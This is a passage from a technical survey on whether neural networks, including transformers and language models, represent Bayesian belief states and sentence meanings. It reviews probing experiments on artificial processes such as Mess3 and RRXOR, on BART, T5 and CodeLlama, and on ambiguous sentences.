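when w includes everything about the past that affects the future. Two posteriors that give the same sum for every future are interchangeable, so perfect prediction doesn't determine which of them the network encodes. People write about a great many things, which means that a great many facts affect some possible text. But if a fact rarely affects what people write, ignoring it barely increases the average loss.

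A transformer could have the same final-layer embedding at the end of the text for even the two coins. That embedding only has to yield the probabilities for the first toss, because later positions can attend to the description of the coin to predict the second. Experiments on artificial processes with known belief states can test whether trained transformers encode the difference in that embedding anyway.

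## Belief states in networks trained on processes with known answers

If researchers design the process that generates a network's training data, they can calculate the correct posterior for every input and compare it with the network's activations. They have usually recovered much of the posterior from the activations, but in some tasks they could also recover it from an untrained network.

### Uncertainty in networks trained to output the mean

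Squared error is a good test case because its ideal output is the posterior mean, which doesn't indicate how spread out the posterior is. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017) used this loss to train small networks on tasks modelled on perception experiments. In one task, cue combination, the network estimates an object's position from two noisy signals. Each signal is the activity of 50 simulated neurons, and stronger activity means a more reliable signal. Reliability varies from trial to trial, and the only feedback is the object's true position.

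The best estimate weights each signal in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. Suppose a sound suggests that a bat is 10 metres along a barn wall, while a glimpse suggests 16 metres. If both signals have a variance of 1, the best estimate is 13 metres. If the sound instead has a variance of 9, the weights are 0.1 for the sound and 0.9 for the glimpse, and the best estimate is 15.4 metres.

The networks learned to do this quickly. After only 50 training examples, a network gave more weight to the stronger signal, although the two signals had been equally strong in every example. In tests where one signal could be up to five times as strong as the other, its error was 10.9% above the lowest possible.

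Once a network has combined two signals into an estimate, its task doesn't require information about how reliable that estimate is. Orhan and Ma tested whether the hidden layer (the layer between input and output) had kept this information anyway. They froze the trained hidden layer, connected it to a larger network that also received a third signal, and trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three. The larger network received information about the first two signals only through the frozen layer. If that layer had encoded only their combined mean, the larger network couldn't have weighted that mean correctly against the third signal. But it performed close to the optimum, so the frozen layer must have preserved much of the information about the posterior's width. The same was true of a hidden layer trained to convert an object's position relative to the eyes into its position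 relative to the head.

The many-query theorem doesn't explain this, because the hidden layer had finished training before the third signal appeared. A simpler explanation is that the layer had 200 units for 100 inputs, so it didn't need to discard any information. Orhan and Ma expect the result to be common, since even random weighted sums of an input tend to preserve most of its information. Training still made the information easier to use. In networks with random hidden weights, where only the output weights were trained, the error on cue combination was more than twice the optimum.

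They also found how some networks encoded their uncertainty. In the eye-to-head task, a more reliable input made fewer hidden units respond, but those units responded more strongly. Input strength had a correlation of 0.81 with the sparsity of the hidden activity and only 0.09 with its average level. This code for uncertainty is a by-product of making the estimate the same for strong and weak signals that suggest the same position, because the weights that achieve this also make the hidden activity sparser as the signal gets stronger.

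### Recurrent networks compared with ideal agents

A recurrent network has to carry information forward in a state vector, so researchers can compare that vector with an ideal agent's belief. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for 14 tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. In the simplest task, each episode begins with a new coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value, and the network predicts 20 tosses under log loss. Its weights stay fixed during the episode, so it has to store what it learns about the coin in its state. This kind of training is called meta-training because the network learns how to learn about new coins.

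The ideal agent only has to count heads and tails. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss, which is 3/5 after two heads and one tail. Nine other prediction tasks used different distributions. The remaining four were bandit tasks, in which the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts and was trained on its winnings.

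After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal agents. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues gave a trained network and the ideal agent the same inputs, and trained a small separate network to convert one's states into the other's. They then checked whether a converted state produced the right output in the agent that received it.

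Converting the recurrent network's states into the ideal agent's states worked well. The reverse conversion was less reliable, and the recurrent network sometimes produced noticeably different outputs when given the converted states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more information than the task requires. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, and no function can convert one state into two. Mikulik and colleagues also point out that nothing in the training rewards a minimal representation, which agrees with the results of Braun and colleagues on linear networks.

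They also repeated the comparison on untrained networks, and the results weaken two of the findings. Before converting the states, they reduced each network's state vector from 64 or 512 numbers to between two and four dimensions, to match the ideal agent. These dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states, but the same number of dimensions captured 93% to 98% before training, so the high percentage is weak evidence that the networks learned a compact belief. In the bandit tasks, they could often convert the states of untrained networks into the ideal agent's states about as accurately as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to reach a different state after every history, so its state preserves the history, and a flexible enough probe can calculate the belief from it.

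In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) estimated the mutual information, in bits, between the state vector and the true belief over the course of training. This measured how much information the state vector contained about the belief. Their networks estimated the total future reward of each available action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate. The training loss was the squared difference between an estimate and the sum of the reward received and the best estimate at the next step.

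One environment is a corridor with a junction at the end. A sign at the start shows whether the treasure is up or down from the junction, and the agent has to remember it. A corridor of length 50 has 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so a complete belief contains log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best agents encoded about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across training, the correlation between reward and mutual information was 0.82 in this environment and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four others.

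Estimating the value of an action in the corridor might take 5 bits, though choosing the right action doesn't. The treasure is worth 4, and each step of delay reduces its value by 2%, so it is worth about 1.5 from 50 steps away. The network therefore had to distinguish positions where the right move was the same. A network trained only to output the move might have stored much less.

This corridor also involves no uncertainty, because an agent that remembers the sign and its own moves always knows where it is. The other environments test uncertain beliefs. In a second version of the corridor, each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3, and the best agents had mutual information of at least 4.5 bits. In another environment, the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy altitude reading and without knowing which way it is facing. There, reward rose sharply as the mutual information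 increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

These correlations could partly reflect where the agents went. A poor agent that never leaves the start of the corridor encounters few different beliefs, which limits how much information its state can contain about them. To test how general the representations were, Lambrechts and colleagues also measured mutual information on histories generated with varying amounts of randomness. Even when every move in these histories was random, mutual information rose as training progressed, so the improvement wasn't only due to better agents visiting more places.

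They then added variables that had no effect on the reward, such as a randomly drifting number that the agent could observe only with noise. During training, the network's information about these variables fell while its information about the relevant ones rose, and both trends continued long after the agent's behaviour had become optimal. The networks discarded some of the irrelevant information even though minimising the loss doesn't require this, leaving a belief about the part of the world that mattered for the task.

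### One belief update in a hidden Markov model

Experiments on transformers have mostly used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after what the process emits next. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer now sees a 1.

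| Current state | Probability before | Probability of emitting a 1 | Product | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products add up to 1/2, so the observer divides each by 1/2. The new belief assigns probability 2/3 to Random, 1/3 to Zero and 0 to One.

In general, write the belief as a row of probabilities η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting token x and moving from state i to state j. The new belief is

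η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This is the same kind of update as the robot's in the corridor of four squares, except that the observer takes no actions.

### The Mess3 fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

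After a single A, the observer's belief goes from one-third for each state to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the probability of the first state to 0.97. If the second token is B instead, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Seeing an A squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller triangle towards the first corner, and B and C do the same for the other corners. Each possible next token squeezes all three of these triangles again, which produces nine, and so on. Plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Such an intricate shape is useful for an experiment because it would be hard to find by accident.

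The transformer had four layers and was trained to minimize log loss on sequences of up to ten tokens. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector of 64 numbers at each token's position. Shai and colleagues recorded this vector, a, after the last layer for every possible sequence, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that brought Wa + c closest to the correct belief. The outputs of this linear probe formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of only 0.0004.

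They ran several controls:

- They applied the method at different points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell along with the network's prediction loss.
- They fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was about the same.
- They shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one. The probe then placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

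For Mess3, a network that predicts the next token perfectly must encode the belief in its final layer, because each belief gives different probabilities for the next token. The experiment also showed that a weighted sum of that layer's activations is enough to recover the belief. Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this, because the scores the network calculates from those activations correspond to log probabilities rather than probabilities.

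### Different beliefs with the same next-token prediction

A process is a harder test when different beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities, as with the fair coin and the coin with two identical sides. The 0–1–random process already has this property. After "01", the observer knows that a random bit comes next, and after "10", the states Zero and One are equally likely, so each token has a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

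Shai and colleagues used a more complex example called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It emits two random bits, followed by a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and then starts again. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

Linear regression couldn't recover these beliefs well from the final layer or any other single layer, but it succeeded when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match) and the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network retained information beyond what it needed to predict the next token, but the final layer, where only the next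 token matters, no longer contained all of it.

The RRXOR result is weaker evidence for an explicit belief than the Mess3 result, because joining the layers gives the regression several times as many activations, including those of early layers that are still close to the raw tokens. Also, no single layer receives all these activations at once, although the computation for later tokens can attend to each layer in turn. The RRXOR result therefore fits poorly with the four-step argument, which places a belief state at a cut between two layers.

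A transformer can predict perfectly without its activations representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that does this on RRXOR, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. They conclude that the linear form is an empirical finding about networks that learn by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while attention combines all the earlier tokens in a single step. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how one-layer transformers handle this difference on versions of Mess3. They found that attention adds up the changes in belief that each earlier token would justify on its own, with each change reduced according to how long ago the token appeared.

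In one version, the hidden state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its matching token with probability 0.6. A single A then raises the probability of the first state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. A token's influence falls to 55% of its previous value with each step, so an A one step earlier adds another 0.15. Adding both corrections to 0.33 gives 0.75 after two As, while Bayes' rule gives 0.73. After ten As, the sum reaches 0.92, but the correct probability is 0.82. The sum is too high because the amount each A adds doesn't depend on how confident the observer already is.

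The trained networks matched this account in detail. Attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were involved. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sums but not the correct beliefs. The small network that follows attention then transformed this fractal into the fractal of correct beliefs. The activations after attention matched the sums closely when the probability of emitting the matching token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less closely outside that range.

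The sums also indicate how well a linear probe could do on the raw text. The probe can only add separate contributions from the tokens, so it can't reproduce the correct beliefs exactly, but it can come close, as 0.75 and 0.73 show.

Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted a case in which a single attention head (one of the parallel units that perform attention) wouldn't be enough. If the process moves to each of the other two states with a probability above 1/3, each of them is more likely at the next step than the current state. Evidence for a state now is therefore evidence against it one step later and for it two steps later, so the corrections should alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one handled the positive corrections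 and the other the negative ones, and the complete geometry appeared.

This is better evidence about a mechanism than a successful probe, because it explains how the weights construct the belief and when they will fail to do so. But it covers only that construction, and only in very small transformers trained on one family of processes.

### Processes with several parts

The Mess3 and RRXOR processes have three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. A complete list of state probabilities for natural language would have far more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so the 2024 paper concludes that any belief geometry in a language model must be compressed.

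One way to compress a belief is to treat it as several smaller ones. Suppose the probability that the bat is an animal is 0.3, and the probability that the window is open is 0.5. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.15, and the two numbers determine the whole posterior. But if live bats nearly always come in through open windows, the probability of both might be 0.28, and a network that stored only 0.3 and 0.5 would lose the correlation between the two facts.

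Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers use this kind of compression. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, with an arbitrary label for each of the 432 possible combinations. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as having five parts. A joint representation of the beliefs would vary in 242 dimensions, 135 of which would account for 95% of the variation. Separate representations of the five parts would need only ten dimensions in total.

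During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about ten. A linear map from the activations recovered the belief geometry of each part. Results were similar in a larger transformer with 480 numbers per token, enough to hold all 242 dimensions, so a lack of space doesn't explain the compression.

When the parts weren't independent, the networks still represented them separately at first, although this made their predictions worse. Later in training, they added dimensions to capture the dependence between them. The paper describes this as a bias towards dividing the world into parts. If larger models have the same bias, their beliefs could be easier to find than the size of a full posterior suggests, but they could also be wrong about how facts depend on each other.

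Two of the five processes weren't ordinary hidden Markov models. They belonged to a wider class with the same update rule, in which the numbers being updated must give valid probabilities for future tokens but don't have to be probabilities of hidden states. Shai and colleagues call this list of numbers a predictive vector. The name also suits ordinary hidden Markov models, because infinitely many of them can generate exactly the same text, and successful decoding doesn't show that the network uses the experimenter's model.

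These experiments tested how networks arrange beliefs. Unlike experiments on RRXOR, they didn't test whether networks retain information that matters only later, because the belief about each part corresponded exactly to the probabilities for that part's next output.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. It proves that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay so after every update, even though the agents interact. The observer can therefore track each agent separately without losing information. In transformers trained on such interactions, linear maps recovered separate beliefs about the two agents.

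### From artificial processes to language

Researchers can't calculate the correct belief state for ordinary text, so they can't repeat these experiments exactly on a large language model, but they can test weaker predictions. Shai and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues, who found that a single activation vector in a transformer trained on natural language contains information about several future tokens. Activations from the middle layers gave the most accurate predictions of more distant tokens. This resembles the RRXOR result, in which information about the more distant future was missing from the final layer. But information about the next few tokens is much less than a posterior over the situations that a text might describe.

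The artificial processes also have the advantage over language that training covers the short sequences the researchers later test, and that the networks come close to the lowest possible loss. Shai and colleagues note that large language models aren't optimal predictors, and that it is unclear how their errors would distort the belief geometry.

The 2024 paper also acknowledges that it didn't test whether the transformer uses its belief representations to carry out Bayesian updates. *Beliefs in feedback* hypothesizes that transformers represent each agent's belief geometry and that these representations have causal effects, but linear regression can't test the second claim.

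## Evidence for sentence meanings inside language models

Researchers who look for sentence meanings in a language model have no correct posterior to compare with, so they have to rely on partial tests. One test is whether paraphrases have similar representations. "The bat is asleep" and "The bat is sleeping" should change a hearer's beliefs in the same way. "The bat is awake" should change them differently, even though it shares most of its words with the first sentence.

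If activations encode meanings, logical relations between sentences should also affect them systematically. A single operation might turn the representation of any sentence into that of its negation. Activations should also reflect entailment in some way. One sentence entails another if the second must be true when the first is, as "The bat flew into the kitchen" entails "The bat moved".

Another test is whether an experimenter can recover the situation that a text describes, including facts that the text doesn't state. For example, a text might say that a box holds only a bat and that someone takes the bat out, without saying that the box is then empty.

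Ambiguous sentences provide the most direct test of whether a model represents belief states. After "Deal with the bat", the household assistant's activations should encode a probability of 0.3 that the speaker means an animal. A model that encoded only the more likely reading could pass all the other tests.

### Translating the messages of artificial agents

Some early evidence came from agents that invent their own messages. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas and colleagues trained pairs of networks to cooperate in simple games, with a shared reward as the only feedback. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The agents communicate by sending each other vectors, called neuralese.

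To translate a vector into English, the paper compares the beliefs that the vector and an English phrase should produce in a listener. Suppose the speaker observes x_a and sends message z to a listener who observes x_b. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief about what the speaker observed should be

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a|z, x_b) = p(z|x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ_x p(z|x) p(x, x_b)

where the sum covers everything the speaker might have observed. The best translation of z is the phrase z′ with the lowest value of

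q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and E averages over the contexts in which the messages occur.

For example, suppose the other car is equally likely to be north or east of the intersection, and it sends a particular vector 80% of the time when it is north and 20% of the time when it is east. Given that vector, the probability that the car is north is 0.8. An English phrase that puts this probability at 0.75 has a divergence of 0.007, while "not sure", which leaves it at 0.5, has a divergence of 0.19.

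Andreas and colleagues also considered translating by action, so that two messages are equivalent if the listener does the same thing after both. They illustrate the difference with a game in which the speaker tells the listener which of three shapes is the target, and the listener pulls a lever labelled "large" or "small" to match the target's size. One language has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The closest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but "few" is the only word that guarantees the listener will pull the right lever. Translating by action can therefore require a false statement, which preserves what the listener needs for this decision but not the belief that the original message would produce.

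Translating by belief still limits how much reward is lost. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the listener chooses the best action given its belief, and q is at most D, then translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). With a divergence of 0.007, the loss is at most 0.12.

The paper compared this method with random translation and with choosing the phrase people used most often in the same situations. The table gives the share of trials in which the listener correctly identified the speaker's situation from two options. A simple statistical model stood in for human listeners, and it agreed with real people's judgements 77% to 83% of the time. The figures for colours and birds come from slides by Andreas and colleagues.

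| Game | Direction | Random | Most frequent phrase | Same belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Colours | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds | Agent to human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Birds | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving | Agent to human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

When an agent was paired with a car that replayed a human's moves and messages, the average reward was 1.35 with random translation, 1.49 with the most frequent phrase and 1.54 with matched beliefs. Two agents that shared their own language earned 1.93. Matching beliefs helped only slightly with driving, but it helped a great deal with colours and birds.

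The researchers calculated these beliefs from how often speakers send each message. The results therefore show what an ideal listener would infer from a vector, but not that the listening network encodes the same belief in its activations.

Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, looked for logical structure in such messages. One network saw a group of objects, some of them marked, and sent a vector to a second network, which had to pick out the marked objects. Andreas and Klein matched these vectors with human descriptions that picked out the same objects, then found simple vector operations that corresponded to "not", "and" and "or". Nobody had designed the messages to have this structure. However, the games involved only a few properties, and picking out objects is much easier than describing events.

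### Situations decoded from BART and T5

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models represent the situation a text describes. They used BART and T5, which each have an encoder that turns a text into one vector per token and a decoder that generates new text from those vectors. They fine-tuned both models on Alchemy, a dataset of people's instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on text from TextWorld, a text-based game about rooms, containers and objects.

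The models were trained to predict what comes next, so they never received a record of what the beakers or rooms contained. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to identify which statements about the current situation were true. To determine whether a door was locked, for example, they gave the probe the average vector for the words that mentioned the door.

They counted a beaker or object as correct only if the probe got every statement about it right, and a whole situation as correct only if it got everything right. These are the percentages:

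| | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, per object or pair | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
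| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The pretrained models clearly encoded some information about the consequences of events. Most of the improvement came from pretraining on ordinary text, since T5 did nearly as well per object without fine-tuning. But for a single beaker, the gain over a network with random weights was only about 11 percentage points. In TextWorld, where most people would find the task easy, even the best probe got the whole situation right only about half the time.

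The probe's accuracy also depended on which words' vectors it received. In Alchemy, the current contents of a beaker were easiest to decode from the words that first described it, especially the colour word. Later instructions can affect the vector for an earlier word because the encoder reads the whole text before it produces the vectors. When the probe used words describing other beakers, it was hardly more accurate than guessing the most frequent state. In TextWorld, the information was more spread out. With T5, the probe recovered 53.8% of situations from mentions of the relevant objects and 50.4% from mentions of other objects. The last mention of an object was more informative than the first.

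Li, Nye and Andreas then edited the vectors. They wrote two texts with the same initial description. The first ended with an instruction that emptied the first beaker, and the second ended with an instruction that emptied the second beaker. They replaced the first text's vectors for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. No text had produced this combination, but if the vectors encode the beakers' contents, it should represent both beakers as empty. The decoder should then avoid instructions such as draining either of them.

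T5 generated instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty 37.9% and 29.1% of the time from the two original sets of vectors, and 75.4% of the time from the combination. For BART, the figures were 20.4%, 16.1% and 57.7%. So the decoder used information about the situation that the encoder had put in those vectors.

The researchers describe these representations in terms of dynamic semantics, where the meaning of a text so far is the set of situations that are still possible. A statement is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. This is a coarse kind of belief because it leaves out probabilities. If a key has a 0.3 chance of fitting one door and a 0.7 chance of fitting another, the statements that it fits the first door and that it fits the second are both "unknown". In Alchemy nothing is unknown, because the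 initial description and the instructions determine the contents of every beaker.

### State tracking in later models

Most current language models process text strictly from left to right, so a word's vector can't change when later text describes a new event. Unlike BART and T5, these models therefore can't store an object's latest state in the vectors for the words that first described it. They could instead update a summary of the whole situation after every sentence, like the robot in the corridor.

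Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* using stories about seven boxes. Each story lists the boxes' contents, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained one set of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word to predict which box each object was in, and another set to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

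For the objects mentioned in a story, the probes for all the boxes were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes for the single box were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also probed the model at the full stop before the final sentence, where the text hasn't yet shown which box matters, but probing at the last word gave better results. They conclude that the model collects the relevant information once it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

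This fits the analysis of transformers under the many-query theorem, since later tokens can attend to the original sentences.

The probes found the queried box's earlier contents and its final contents in about the same layers. If the model had updated the box step by step through its layers, the earlier contents should have appeared in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones, so it didn't do that either. Li and colleagues had trained models that combine rearrangements of objects in larger and larger groups at higher layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models behave differently because the text names every object, so the model can look up the object instead of calculating where it is.

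They traced part of this lookup. When a story puts a watch into Box 1, attention heads in the middle layers find the earlier mention of Box 1 and pass on the position of "watch" in the text. Heads in later layers use that position to retrieve the word. Before that retrieval, the activations indicate where the answer is in the text, which is useful for a decision but isn't yet a belief about the box.

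The model handles the removal of an object more crudely. It tags the object, and the tag suppresses the object's name in the answer, whichever box the question is about. A proper record of the boxes would delete the object from one box only. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict new kinds of mistakes, confirmed that the model made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. They could not have detected this shortcut from good answers on the original stories alone.

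### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

Other researchers look for meaning in a model's predictions instead of its activations. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2024) represent a text by the probabilities the model assigns to every possible continuation of it. To compare two sentences, they sample continuations of each and compare how probable all of these continuations are after each sentence. "The bat is asleep" and "The bat is sleeping" count as having the same meaning if the model assigns the same probabilities to continuations of both.

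The comparison can also be asymmetric. Most text that could follow "There is a pipistrelle in the loft" could also follow "There is an animal in the loft", but the reverse holds less often, because the animal might be a squirrel. On tests of sentence similarity, the method agreed with human judgements better than other methods that used neither prompts nor further training. It could also detect some cases of entailment.

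This representation is similar to a belief state over future text, which a good predictor must provide anyway. It includes more than meaning, because a formal and an informal report can describe the same state of the world but lead readers to expect different sentences next.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) made a stronger claim in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. Their argument assumes that writers try to be informative and avoid saying things their readers already know. A writer who has just said "The bat flew into the kitchen" is unlikely to add "The bat moved". For an ideal model that knows exactly how often people write each text, they proposed that sentence x entails sentence y when

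p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where p(x, y) is the probability of a text that consists of x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability of a text that stops after x. The right-hand side measures how willing writers are to add y when it is completely redundant, because they have only just written it. If they are equally unwilling to add y after x, then x must already have told readers that y is true.

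In 2023 the authors published an erratum saying that the test can't distinguish entailment from near contradiction. If y nearly contradicts x, a truthful writer who has said x will seldom be able to add y, which lowers the left-hand side, but y would then be very informative, which raises it. If these effects cancel out, the ratio is the same as for a redundant sentence, and the near contradiction passes the test. This error matters for recovering meaning because entailment and contradiction are close to opposites.

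Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tested the method on real models and human-written text in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The score predicted entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. They traced the reversal to the theory's assumption about redundancy, since people repeat themselves more than it allows. So sentence probabilities contain information about entailment, but extracting it requires an accurate theory of why people write what they do.

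### The dispute over form and meaning

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) argues that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. It defines meaning as the relation between an expression's form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts impersonating one of them. Its replies are convincing in small talk. But when the other person describes a newly invented coconut catapult, or needs help with an attacking bear, the octopus can't connect the words to anything.

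Li, Nye and Andreas present their probes as an empirical response. Their models had seen only text, yet the models' activations encoded facts that followed from the text without appearing in it. This is effective against the claim that such a model can represent only surface patterns, but less so against the claim about reference, because a probe connects a vector to the researchers' description of a beaker, and neither is connected to an actual beaker. Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that the coconut catapult example involves a far richer world than their experiments did.

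Andreas (2022) responds to the part of the objection about intentions. If predicting words leads a model to infer properties of the writer, these can include the goals and beliefs behind the writer's choice of words, and the inferences can influence the text the model generates. On this account, language models represent communicative intentions in a narrow sense, even though they never observe them.

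In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of doing so. In their view, a language model's states can carry information that the model got from people's writing, and training that rewards accurate answers, such as training on human feedback, can supply the selection. They conclude that a model doesn't need a body or a camera for its states to refer to things.

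*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) revives the argument from intentions. Many sentences can literally express different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intention determines which. In "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered", "it" most naturally refers to the plate, but a speaker could use it to refer to something else. According to this argument, if a language model has no intentions, nothing determines what its words mean.

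This argument concerns the sentences a model produces, whereas a belief state concerns the sentences it receives, whose writers usually do have intentions for the model to infer. Bender and Koller's argument is also limited, because it covers only systems trained only on form. The household assistant also learns from losses that depend on whether an animal was really in the house, so its training connects the word "bat" to something outside the text. Neither side of the dispute addresses whether a network's activations encode probabilities.

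### Several readings of an ambiguous sentence

Users of language models often see no sign of uncertainty about meaning. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, report that models often commit to one interpretation of an ambiguous request without mentioning the others. They used reinforcement learning to train models to list the possible interpretations with an answer to each, which increased the number of valid answers the models covered.

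A single answer doesn't prove that a model has only one reading of a question, because the answer may reflect only the likelier reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the number of correct answers to a question from the number a particular model can give. A question about *The Jungle Book* may have a different answer for each of two films, but a model that has learned about only one of them won't treat the question as ambiguous. The paper finds that larger, more capable models tend to give more of the valid answers.

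*Trick or Neat* (2025) finds that linear probes on a model's activations can also reliably distinguish ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. Its ambiguous sentences include ones like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) adds a direction for ambiguity to a model's activations and measures how much this changes the model's preference for an ambiguous interpretation. But representing that a sentence is ambiguous is different from representing a probability for each reading, because the sentence would be ambiguous whether a reading had probability 0.3 or 0.7.

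Many experiments on word senses avoid uncertainty by supplying a context that settles the meaning. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared pairs of sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses. In three models, the two vectors for the word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more similar, while the predictions for the next word differed most in the final layers. Similarity between late-layer vectors can therefore be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. But in some of the pairs, such as one that includes "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue comes after the ambiguous word. A left-to-right model can't use that clue when it processes the ambiguous word, so part of the difference must have another cause.

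Garden-path sentences provide a better test because they are temporarily ambiguous. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model represents both readings at this point. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, a very small model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to grammatical objects, for example, and others to subjects.

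On average, the ambiguous fragments activated more than half of the features for each reading. The two averages could not both exceed 50% if every fragment activated features for only one reading, so the model must represent both readings of at least some fragments. A separate probe for grammatical structure also gave both readings moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly.

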